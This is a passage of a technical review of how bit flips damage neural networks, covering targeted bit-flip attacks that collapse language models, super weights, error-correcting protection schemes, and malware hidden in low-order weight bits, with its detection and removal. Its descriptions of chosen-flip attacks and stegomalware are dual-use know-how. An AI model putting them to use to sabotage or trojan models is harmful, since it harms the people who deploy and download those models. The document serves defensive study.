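In two tests on language models, the effect of a fault depended most on the bit's position within the number. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) injected single mantissa-bit faults into ten layers of GPT-2, and perplexity rose significantly for only one layer. That one rise could be chance, since ten tests at the 95% level give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into a small model's arithmetic during training, rather than into its stored weights. The faulty register held 32 bits, apparently two 16-bit numbers. In each half, only faults in the five bits just below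 the sign bit raised the loss noticeably, and faults in the top three of those bits produced "not a number".

### Random and chosen flips in quantized networks

An 8-bit integer weight has no exponent, so no single flip can make it enormous. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, found that 100 random flips lowered a small 8-bit classifier's accuracy by less than 1%. But across 12 networks, between 2 and 24 chosen flips were enough to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. The chosen flips did their damage in combination, and accidentally flipping extra bits reduced it.

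Random flips occasionally hit a critical bit too. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped each bit of the main weight matrices of OPT-125M, a small 8-bit language model, with probability 0.0003. These matrices hold about 85 million weights, so each trial flipped about 200,000 bits. In most of the 500 trials, perplexity stayed close to normal, but in 26 it exceeded 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

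They traced some of these collapses to single bits that could reproduce the damage alone. If each collapse came from one such bit, a failure rate of 5.2% would imply about 180 critical bits, or one in four million.

The traced bits belonged to weights that all multiplied the same input. An error in a weight changes the layer's output by the error times the input. This input reached about 6, while neighbouring inputs mostly stayed within 0.2, so the same bit flip changed the output about 30 times as much there as elsewhere.

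Liu and Chen reduce this risk by rotating the inputs and applying the opposite rotation to the weights. The layer computes the same function, apart from rounding, but the rotation spreads a large input over many smaller ones. A value of 6 spread evenly over 768 inputs becomes about 0.2 in each. No rotated model collapsed in 1,000 trials with random bit flips. So two sets of weights can compute the same function but have very different worst cases. The rotation made models 5 to 14% slower at processing a prompt.

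### Single flips in language models

*SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping one chosen bit can reduce a language model's accuracy to nearly zero. This happened in both small and large models, and with both bfloat16 and 8-bit integers.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, compared three models in 8-bit form. They took 64 candidate bits from each of five search methods and flipped them one at a time. The table adds up the results on a four-choice test of general knowledge. The five lists may overlap, so the totals may count some bits more than once.

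| Model | Accuracy before | Relative drop if the model only guessed | Candidates that cost 10 to 50% of accuracy | Candidates that cost 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.1% | 47% | 83 of 320 | 2 of 320 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.4% | 54% | 2 of 320 | 3 of 320 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 61% | 3 of 320 | 120 of 320 |

Much of the reason Mistral looks far more fragile than Llama is the way damage is measured. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so Llama can fall to that level without losing half of its accuracy. One method found 61 bits that each raised Llama's perplexity from 8.4 to over 1,000, yet nearly all of them count as moderate damage in the table. In three models that use Llama-2 to answer open questions about images, all 64 bits from that method reduced accuracy by at least half.

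Gemma does seem sturdier. Only one of the five methods found bits that harmed it seriously, though another method might find more. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma has fewer extreme activations, which would fit the finding about OPT-125M, but they didn't test this.

At least 14 bit flips in Llama each lowered its accuracy by less than 10% but made it give the same answer to more than half of the questions.

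### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single weight to zero can raise a language model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. According to Apple, where the research took place, Llama-7B has one such "super weight", and removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, does only slight damage. The models on Apple's list have between one and six super weights each, mostly in early layers.

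A super weight produces an extremely large activation, which residual connections carry through all the later layers. One effect is to lower the probability of very common words such as "the". Without the super weight, those words become much more likely and the model's output stops making sense.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models. Zeroing the listed weights raised OLMo-7B's perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, though its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activations in all 1,000 texts tested, so the model's dependence on them isn't specific to particular inputs.

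They zeroed the largest weights in five other models, saw no measurable effect, and concluded that super weights aren't universal. But they searched those models by weight size alone, which Yu and colleagues had already found to be a poor way to identify super weights, so they may have missed some.

Models that divide their work among experts may depend less on single weights. Wesel (2025) tested four such models in *Language models are getting harder to kill* and found super weights only in Qwen3-MoE, in the same three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as pivotal. Whole neurons can also be critical. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that silencing three neurons in a model with 72 billion weights raised perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude.

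None of this conflicts with the tolerance for low-order changes, because these tests removed a super weight completely.

### Damage is concentrated twice

Critical weights tend to cluster in a few layers, and within each weight, flips in the high-order bits cause nearly all the damage. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, November 2026) estimated how much damage flips in each weight of an 8-bit ResNet-18 could do. The most sensitive 1% of weights were all in layers that hold 24.8% of the network. Within an 8-bit weight, the top three bits account for 98.4% of the expected squared error from random flips.

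Protecting the top four bits in the sensitive layers therefore covers only about 12% of the network's bits. When 6% of the bits in those layers flipped, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 15.0% without protection but stayed at 95.0% with it. The low-order bits of the other layers have little effect on accuracy, so they can store the data needed to repair the protected bits.

### Parity and error-correcting codes

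The simplest protection is a parity bit, an extra bit chosen to make the total number of 1s even. For the data 0010, the parity bit is 1. If one bit flips, the number of 1s becomes odd, which reveals an error but not its position. If two bits flip, the number is even again, so the errors go undetected.

Several parity bits that cover overlapping groups can locate an error. This is the idea of a Hamming code. Take the 8-bit weight 39 from the first section, which is 00100111 in binary, and protect its top four bits, 0010. The code arranges these four data bits and three check bits in seven positions:

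| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | check | check | top bit | check | second bit | third bit | fourth bit |
| Value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The check bit in position 1 makes the number of 1s in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 even. The check bit in position 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the one in position 4 does so for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. This makes the check bits 0, 1 and 1. Writing them over the lowest three bits of the weight changes it from 39 to 35, or from 0.156 to 0.140 if each step is 0.004.

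Suppose a fault now flips the top bit, which turns 35 into −93. The first two groups now have an odd number of 1s, while the third still has an even number. Adding the positions of the two failed checks gives 1 + 2 = 3, the position of the top bit. Flipping that bit back restores 35. The weight has permanently lost a little precision, but any single error in its top four bits can be repaired.

Longer codes need fewer check bits in proportion to their data. With r check bits, a Hamming code can locate an error in any of 2^r − 1 positions, so seven check bits are enough for 127 positions. It still repairs only one error per codeword, which is a block of data together with its check bits. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) describes a version common in computer memory, which adds one more parity bit so that it can repair one error and detect two. Eight check bits for every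 64 bits of data take up 12.5% more memory. BCH codes can repair several errors per codeword but need more check bits.

### Check bits inside the weights

Storing check bits inside the weights avoids using extra memory. Weight nulling, a method from 2017, stores a parity bit in each weight. When the check fails, the method replaces the weight with a value that keeps the distortion small, according to *ESupNNet* (2026). Judging by the method's name, that value is probably zero, which is usually much less harmful than a flipped top bit.

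Guan, Ning and colleagues (2019), in *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN*, presented what they describe as the first memory protection that needs no extra space. It relies on a training scheme that shapes the distribution of the weights. Keeping weights small can make room for check bits even at the top of a number. The top two bits of an 8-bit integer between −64 and 63 are always identical, so one of them can hold a check bit.

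Opportunistic parity (2021), value-aware parity (2022) and E3-CODE (2026) also keep their check bits inside the weights. Rahaman and colleagues compare them with SANAI under bursts of errors. The table shows the share of original accuracy that networks kept, averaged over eight combinations of image classifier and dataset.

| Method | 1.5% of bits wrong | 3% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight nulling | 98% | 19% | 1% |
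| Opportunistic parity | 97% | 88% | 6% |
| Value-aware parity | 98% | 94% | 58% |
| E3-CODE | 99% | 97% | 72% |
| E3-CODE-H, its strongest version | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| SANAI | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The older methods clearly improved over time, but SANAI's small lead over E3-CODE-H is weaker evidence of improvement because the figures for the other methods come from the E3-CODE paper, which used different trained networks. The older methods also store check bits beside the data they protect, so a burst of errors can damage both. SANAI stores its check bits in other layers, and its standard tests add no errors to those layers.

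### How SANAI works

SANAI protects a trained network without retraining it, in four steps.

1. It flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. It then selects the most fragile layers until they make up a chosen share of the weights, usually 20% for CIFAR-10 and 40% for ImageNet. The remaining layers become carriers for the check bits.
2. It encodes the top three or four bits of each weight in the fragile layers. With three bits, a group of 16 weights supplies 48 data bits, for which a BCH code computes 88 check bits. The code can repair up to 12 errors in a codeword.
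3. It writes the check bits into the low-order bits of the carriers, five to a weight, after scrambling them with a secret key.
4. When a device reads the weights, the key recovers the check bits, and the decoder repairs the top bits of the fragile layers. Errors in their lower bits remain.

The key can also decide which weights share a codeword. Chosen flips tend to concentrate on neighbouring weights, which can give one codeword more errors than the code can repair. Rahaman and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 with 500 chosen flips and a lighter code that repairs four errors per codeword. When neighbours shared codewords, 22 codewords had too many errors and accuracy fell to 10.1%. Scattering the same weights with the key left at most three errors in any codeword, and accuracy was 94.9%.

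The protection depends on how the layers are ranked. In one attack on the language model Qwen2-0.5B, ranking layers by the size of their weights left all ten flipped bits unprotected, and the model collapsed as if it had no protection. A ranking that also used the slopes of the loss covered all ten, and the code repaired them.

The next table shows accuracy when random bits flip in the protected layers.

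| Network and task | Weights protected | No errors | 6% of bits wrong | 12% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19% | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 40% | 76.1% | 76.0% | 75.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 44% | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 30% | 62.9% | 62.0% | 53.2% |

The paper's summary says accuracy stays within about one percentage point up to a 12% bit-error rate. This is true of some of these networks, but the last two lost 8 and 10 points. The random-error tests on language models stopped at an 8% error rate.

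### Clean carriers

These results depend on the assumption that errors occur only in the protected layers, not in the carriers. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a 12% error rate in 19% of the weights affects about 2.3% of the network's bits. Rahaman and colleagues argue that low supply voltage and deliberate attacks can produce such localised errors, but a fault that affects the whole memory would also cause errors in the carriers.

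The code can also correct far more codewords when the carriers are clean. With 12% of bits wrong, the 48 exposed data bits of a codeword contain about six errors on average, and only 0.35% of codewords have more than the 12 errors that the code can correct. If the 88 check bits had the same error rate, the average would rise to about 16, and the code could not correct most codewords.

When Rahaman and colleagues did let errors into the carriers, ResNet-18 still reached 89.3% accuracy at a 12% error rate, against 10.8% without protection. This is hard to reconcile with the code's limit, especially since the carriers' own top bits were unprotected. The loss was larger in language models. With clean carriers, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 7.72 when 6% of the bits in its protected layers were wrong. In a separate test of the model's general knowledge, some check bits were in the protected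 layers and so exposed to errors, and accuracy fell from 77.9% to 51.9% at the same error rate.

The effect of writing the check bits on accuracy is also uncertain. A carrier weight that holds five of them has only three bits left for its own value. Even if the weight moves to the nearest number with the required low bits, it can move by up to 16 steps. Changes this large should alter at least some answers. The six runs listed use different settings and should write different data into the carriers, yet ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without errors is exactly 82.83% in all of them. The figure may therefore be the accuracy of the original network.

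### The 48% ceiling

The room in the carriers limits how much of a network SANAI can protect. With three protected bits, each protected weight needs 3 × 88/48 = 5.5 check bits, and each carrier weight holds 5. If x is the protected share of the weights, the check bits fit only if

5.5x ≤ 5(1 − x)

which gives x ≤ 47.6%, the paper's ceiling of about 48%. Protecting four bits per weight, as most of the ImageNet tests and all the language-model tests do, raises the need to 7.3 check bits and lowers the ceiling to about 41%.

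Above the ceiling, the remaining check bits go into the protected layers. In one ResNet-18 run with 52.8% of the weights protected, accuracy stayed at 95.0% even at a 12% error rate. In another run, with 56.5% of the weights protected and some check bits exposed, accuracy fell to 79.1% at a 6% error rate.

Even within the limit, protection can cover too little of the network. When SANAI protected 10% of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, it repaired every codeword after an attack flipped 500 chosen bits, but accuracy was only 1.5% because the attack had also damaged the unprotected 90%.

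Coarser number formats leave less room for check bits. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that in an 8-bit format, the check bits need about 13% of a network's bits, and about 62% are available. In a 4-bit format, more layers are fragile and fewer bits are spare, so the check bits need about 70%, but only 18% are available. The method then can't protect all the fragile layers without extra memory.

*ESupNNet* raises a more general objection to methods that claim no overhead. If some bits of a weight are free to hold check bits, engineers could have removed them beforehand and built smaller hardware. For example, storing SANAI's full carriers in 3 bits each and keeping the check bits in the space saved would take the same amount of memory. The advantage of hiding check bits in the weights is that an existing 8-bit network keeps its file size and format, and the memory needs no extra cells.

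## Detecting and erasing data in low-order bits

The spare bits that can hold check bits can also hold data hidden from a network's user. Someone who downloads a network may want to check it for such a payload, or just remove any that might be there. A payload is easier to detect when the low-order bits are normally predictable, and overwriting those bits removes it safely if they have little effect on the network's accuracy.

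### Two kinds of redundancy

A bit can be redundant either because a reader could predict it or because the network works without it. Lossless compression removes the first kind of redundancy, shrinking the file while still letting a reader restore every bit. Quantization and LSB substitution rely on the second kind.

Entropy measures how predictable a symbol is. If the symbol takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

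H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For independent symbols, entropy is the smallest average number of bits per symbol that a lossless code can reach. A bit that is 0 half the time has an entropy of 1. A bit that is 0 in 99% of cases has an entropy of 0.08, so an ideal code could shrink a long run of such bits to about a twelfth of its length.

In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of each part of the weights in several bfloat16 language models. The sign bit and the seven mantissa bits had nearly full entropy. The eight exponent bits carried only about 2.6 bits of information, and only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred.

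The two kinds of redundancy are therefore found at opposite ends of a weight's bits. The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, so it carries almost no information, but flipping it can ruin the network. The last mantissa bit is nearly random, so a lossless compressor has to keep it, even though changing it hardly affects the network.

### From 16 bits to 11

The sign, mantissa and exponent together carry about 1 + 7 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits of information, a third less than the 16 bits they occupy. Zhang and colleagues get close to this limit by leaving the sign and mantissa unchanged and compressing the exponents with a Huffman code, which gives common exponents short codewords and rare ones long ones. This takes about 11 bits per weight and shrinks Llama-3.1-405B from 812 to 551 GB without changing any of its outputs.

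Exponents are predictable mainly because weights roughly follow a bell curve. Zhu and colleagues calculated that numbers drawn from a standard bell curve and rounded to bfloat16 have an exponent entropy of 2.545 bits. The table shows where this figure comes from. Each row covers one exponent, except the last, which combines all smaller exponents.

| Size of the weight, in standard deviations | Share of weights | Ideal codeword length |
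|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 4.5% | 4.5 bits |
| 1 to 2 | 27.2% | 1.9 bits |
| 1/2 to 1 | 30.0% | 1.7 bits |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 18.5% | 2.4 bits |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 9.8% | 3.4 bits |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 5.0% | 4.3 bits |
| Below 1/16 | 5.0% | 5.3 bits or more |

In *ZIPSERV* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven neighbouring exponents covered an average of 97.1% of the weights across 3,875 weight matrices from real networks, close to the 97.5% that the bell curve predicts. The saving from lossless compression therefore has little to do with what a network has learned, and it frees none of the bits that a payload would use.

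### What a payload changes

Encrypted data also look random, so writing them into the low-order bits replaces one nearly random pattern with another. The original bits are slightly more likely to be 0 than 1, because a bell curve contains more small values than large ones between any two powers of two. The top mantissa bit is 0 in about 58% of weights and the second in about 54%. The imbalance roughly halves with each lower bit, and an encrypted payload removes it from the bits it overwrites.

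A simple test would count the zeros in the highest overwritten bit. The next table estimates how many float32 weights this test needs to detect the missing imbalance at three standard errors.

| Lowest bits overwritten | Normal share of zeros in the highest of them | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51.1% | 18,000 |
| 19 | 50.6% | 70,000 |
| 16 | 50.07% | 5 million |
| 8 | 50.0003% | 300 billion |

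A better test would use more than one bit, and real weights don't follow a bell curve exactly. Still, the estimate shows why an encrypted payload in the lowest 8 bits is nearly undetectable to anyone who has only the altered file.

Unencrypted files are much easier to find. In plain English text, the first bit of every byte is 0. If the other seven bits are balanced, only 44% of the payload's bits are 1s. In a million weights with 8 overwritten bits each, that share is over 300 standard errors from an even split. If such a file fills only some of the weights, the bit statistics also change abruptly where it ends. If someone converted a network from bfloat16 to float32, the lowest 16 bits of every weight should be zero, so even encrypted data would be obvious there.

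Detecting a change is trivial with a copy of the original network, because a single differing bit reveals it. Overwriting the lowest k bits of every weight with random data leaves only about one weight in 2^k unchanged.

### The first detectors

Gilkarov and Dubin presented what they describe as the first detectors for such payloads in *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks* (2023). They used large collections of image classifiers with only about 2,000 weights each, and filled the lowest 1 to 23 bits of every weight with a malware file. They trained standard classification programs on 80% of the clean and altered networks and tested them on the rest. The table shows the share of networks labelled correctly by the most successful program, which took the weights themselves as input.

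| Lowest bits filled | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 18 | 86% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| 17 | 50% | 93% | 76% | 39% |
| 16 | 24% | 47% | 44% | 16% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% | 15% | 12% |

An accuracy of 12% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, probably because every altered network had a nearly identical clean twin. If Gilkarov and Dubin split the networks at random, about 80% of those in the test had a twin in the training data with the opposite label. A program that gave each network its twin's label would get all of these wrong and about half of the others right by chance, for an accuracy of 10%. The low figures therefore don't measure how hard the payloads were to detect.

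The high figures may be too optimistic. Every altered network held the same file in the same positions, so the program could learn which values that file gives to particular weights. By the estimate above, 2,000 weights are too few to reveal an encrypted payload in the low 19 bits from how often the highest of those bits is 1. The program might therefore have missed a different file.

Two other kinds of input, based on the gradients of the loss and on how well another network could reconstruct the weights, worked well only when the payload filled nearly the whole mantissa. Gilkarov and Dubin had hoped to build one detector for all networks but instead built a separate one for each architecture.

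### Turning weights into pictures

Gilkarov and Dubin came closer to that goal with their next detector, described in *Model X-Ray* (2024). They split each float32 weight into four bytes and treat each byte as a grey pixel. This turns a network into four square pictures, one for each byte position, which they join and shrink to a standard size. They then train an image network to place pictures of clean networks near one another and far from pictures of altered ones. They classify a new network by which group its picture is closer to.

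The detector needed only six training examples, three well-known ImageNet classifiers and an altered copy of each, whereas earlier detectors had needed about 40,000. In tests on five other classifiers with up to 10 million weights, it made no mistakes when the payload filled 6 or more bits of each weight, but its accuracy was about 60% with 3 bits. On larger architectures, with 10 to 100 million weights and a different payload, its accuracy was at least 70% with 6 or more bits and perfect with 16 or more.

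These results show that a detector can work on architectures it was not trained on. But the payloads were malware files, repeated until they filled the network. Shrinking a picture of several million pixels averages away most of its detail, so the detector probably relied on the files' uneven mix of bytes, a signal that encryption would remove.

They also tried the detector on networks altered with MaleficNet, a 2022 method that spreads each payload bit thinly over many weights and adds an error-correcting code. The best detectors scored 80%. According to the paper, always answering "altered" would score between 66 and 87.5%, depending on the architecture, but would get every clean network wrong. Each selected detector got at least 60% right on clean networks as well as on altered ones. With only three clean networks in the test and many training runs to choose from, some detectors would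 pass that filter by luck.

False alarms are a further problem. A single detector has to work regardless of how many bits a payload fills. The best type of detector scored about 85% on a measure that combined all payload depths, so it could have wrongly flagged up to 30% of clean networks. Model-sharing sites host hundreds of thousands of networks, so even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag thousands of harmless ones.

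Both papers tested only float32 image classifiers and leave 16-bit formats, 8-bit formats and text models to future work. Detection could be easier in the smaller formats because each low-order bit matters more. For example, if the weights in an 8-bit integer format follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 steps, the value 16 is normally 2.4 times as common as the value 31. Overwriting the lowest 4 bits with random data makes all values from 16 to 31 equally common. Counting the values would reveal this change even if the payload is encrypted.

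### Overwriting the payload

Because detection is unreliable, a user can clean every network without first deciding whether it contains hidden data. Dubin (2023), in *Disarming Steganography Attacks Inside Neural Network Models*, argued for such an approach on the grounds that there are endless ways to hide data. The approach involves rounding the weights or changing bits at random.

Erasing a payload relies on the same tolerance as hiding one. Suppose a payload replaced a weight's original low-order bits U with V, and a cleaner now replaces V with random bits W. The cleaned weight differs from the original by W − U, which has the same distribution as V − U. If the network tolerated the payload, it should tolerate the cleaning too. Rounding to the nearest coarser value does even less damage. The argument fails if somebody trained the network around the payload, because the other bits of its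 weights then depend on the payload's values.

The cleaner also has to choose how many bits to replace. Gilkarov and Dubin tested 20 ImageNet classifiers and found that filling the lowest 16 bits lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Filling 20 bits lowered the accuracy of most of the large ones by 2 to 6 points, but MobileNetV3Small fell from 68% to 5%. The cleaner therefore has to replace fewer bits in a compact network, though a payload filling 20 bits would already have been noticeable because it would have ruined the network's accuracy.

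Foundjem and colleagues compared seven cleaning methods on four float32 transformers with payloads in the lowest 19 bits. They measured what percentage of the payload bits a reader could still recover correctly. Guessing gets half of them right, so 50% means the payload is gone.

| Method | Payload bits still correct | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing all 19 bits with a varying pattern | 50.3% | 0.10 |
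| Replacing all 19 bits with one fixed pattern | 50.0% | 0.09 |
| Rounding to 8-bit integers and back | 50.1% | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning on 256 clean examples | 54.7% | 0.38 |
| Adding random noise to all weights | 68.5% | 0.02 |
| Adding noise to selected weights | 90.0% | 0.05 |
| Flipping random bits | 97.3% | 0.01 |

With only 512 test examples per network, the accuracy changes are too small to rank the methods, but the differences in erasure are large. Fine-tuning averaged 54.7% across all 19 bit positions, nearly as good as overwriting. However, small weight changes scramble the lowest bits first, so some of the higher bits may have survived almost intact. Fine-tuning was also far slower, taking 13 seconds per network compared with 0.05 seconds for overwriting.

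Full replacement is certain to erase any payload in the bits it covers. If two networks differ only in their payloads, writing the same pattern into both makes them identical, so no decoder can tell which payload was there. This is why repeating the payload or adding an error-correcting code made no difference in the tests. Foundjem and colleagues recommend their varying pattern because its recovery figures scatter less around 50% than the fixed pattern's. That scatter comes from chance matches between pattern and payload and doesn't help anyone recover the payload, so the two patterns are equally safe.

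The guarantee covers only the bits their method overwrites. By default, the method skips the output layer and the embedding layers, which turn words or image patches into lists of numbers, so a payload there would survive. Data in higher-order bits would also survive. In *(A)iSpy*, zeroing low-order bits removed data written by LSB substitution but not data spread over many weights.

### Reordering the units

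Reordering a network's hidden units can also scramble spread-out data without changing the function the network computes. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) tested this against MaleficNet in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry*. They hid payloads of 100 to 10,240 bytes in five ResNets, with 18 to 152 layers, that classified CIFAR-10 images. Reordering made every payload unreadable without reducing accuracy.

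Retraining and pruning were much less effective at destroying the payload. Retraining for up to 50 passes through the data destroyed it in only one of the five networks. Removing 75% of the weights destroyed it in the three deepest networks, but those networks kept only 76 to 79% of their original accuracy. In ResNet-18, the payload survived even the removal of 95% of the weights, which left the network unusable.

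The defence made the networks 26 to 48% slower, because it reorders each layer's outputs and puts them back in the old order while the network runs. Anyone who can read the instructions for restoring that order can also restore the payload. Rearranging the next layer's weights to match would avoid both problems, but Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues worry that an attacker could then try several orders. An attacker could not try them all, because there are far too many, but might work out the right one from the weights. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also note that sorting the weights into a standard order could defeat the defence. *Find the Lady* (2023) studies whether one can recover the original order of neurons after the rule for reordering them is lost. It finds that even neurons with the same function can have consistently different weights, which would help to tell them apart.

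When only a layer's outputs change places, all the weights leading into a unit move together and keep their order. In the last layers of ResNet-18, a unit has 4,608 incoming weights, so data written by LSB substitution could survive in stretches of several kilobytes. The experiments used only spread-out payloads, so they would not have shown this.

Matching the order across layers closes much of the gap, since it also rearranges the weights inside each unit. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) does this across a whole language model and reaches 100% of the weights, whereas the best earlier method reached less than two thirds. Residual connections are a likely reason for the earlier limit, because all the layers whose outputs they add together must be reordered the same way. The paper reports a minimal loss of performance, which could come from rounding, because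 adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the sum.

Overwriting is therefore more reliable for low-order bits, though it carries a small risk to accuracy. Reordering leaves every payload bit somewhere in the file, but it also disrupts data in the higher bits, so a cautious user can do both.

### Checksums and signatures

Neither method stops somebody from altering the network again, but a cryptographic checksum can reveal a change to even one bit. The checksum is a short number computed from every bit of a file. If the publisher announces it, users can recompute it from their own copy and compare the two. A digital signature also proves that the checksum came from the holder of a secret key, so an attacker without the key can't replace both the file and the checksum undetected.

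These protections work equally well for encrypted payloads and for any number format, and they don't reduce the network's accuracy. But they only detect changes made after signing, so a network that already contained a payload when its publisher signed it will still pass the check. Cleaning a network changes its checksum, so whoever cleans it has to sign it again. Engineers who want to keep error-correcting data in the low-order bits, as SANAI does, have to add it after cleaning and before signing.
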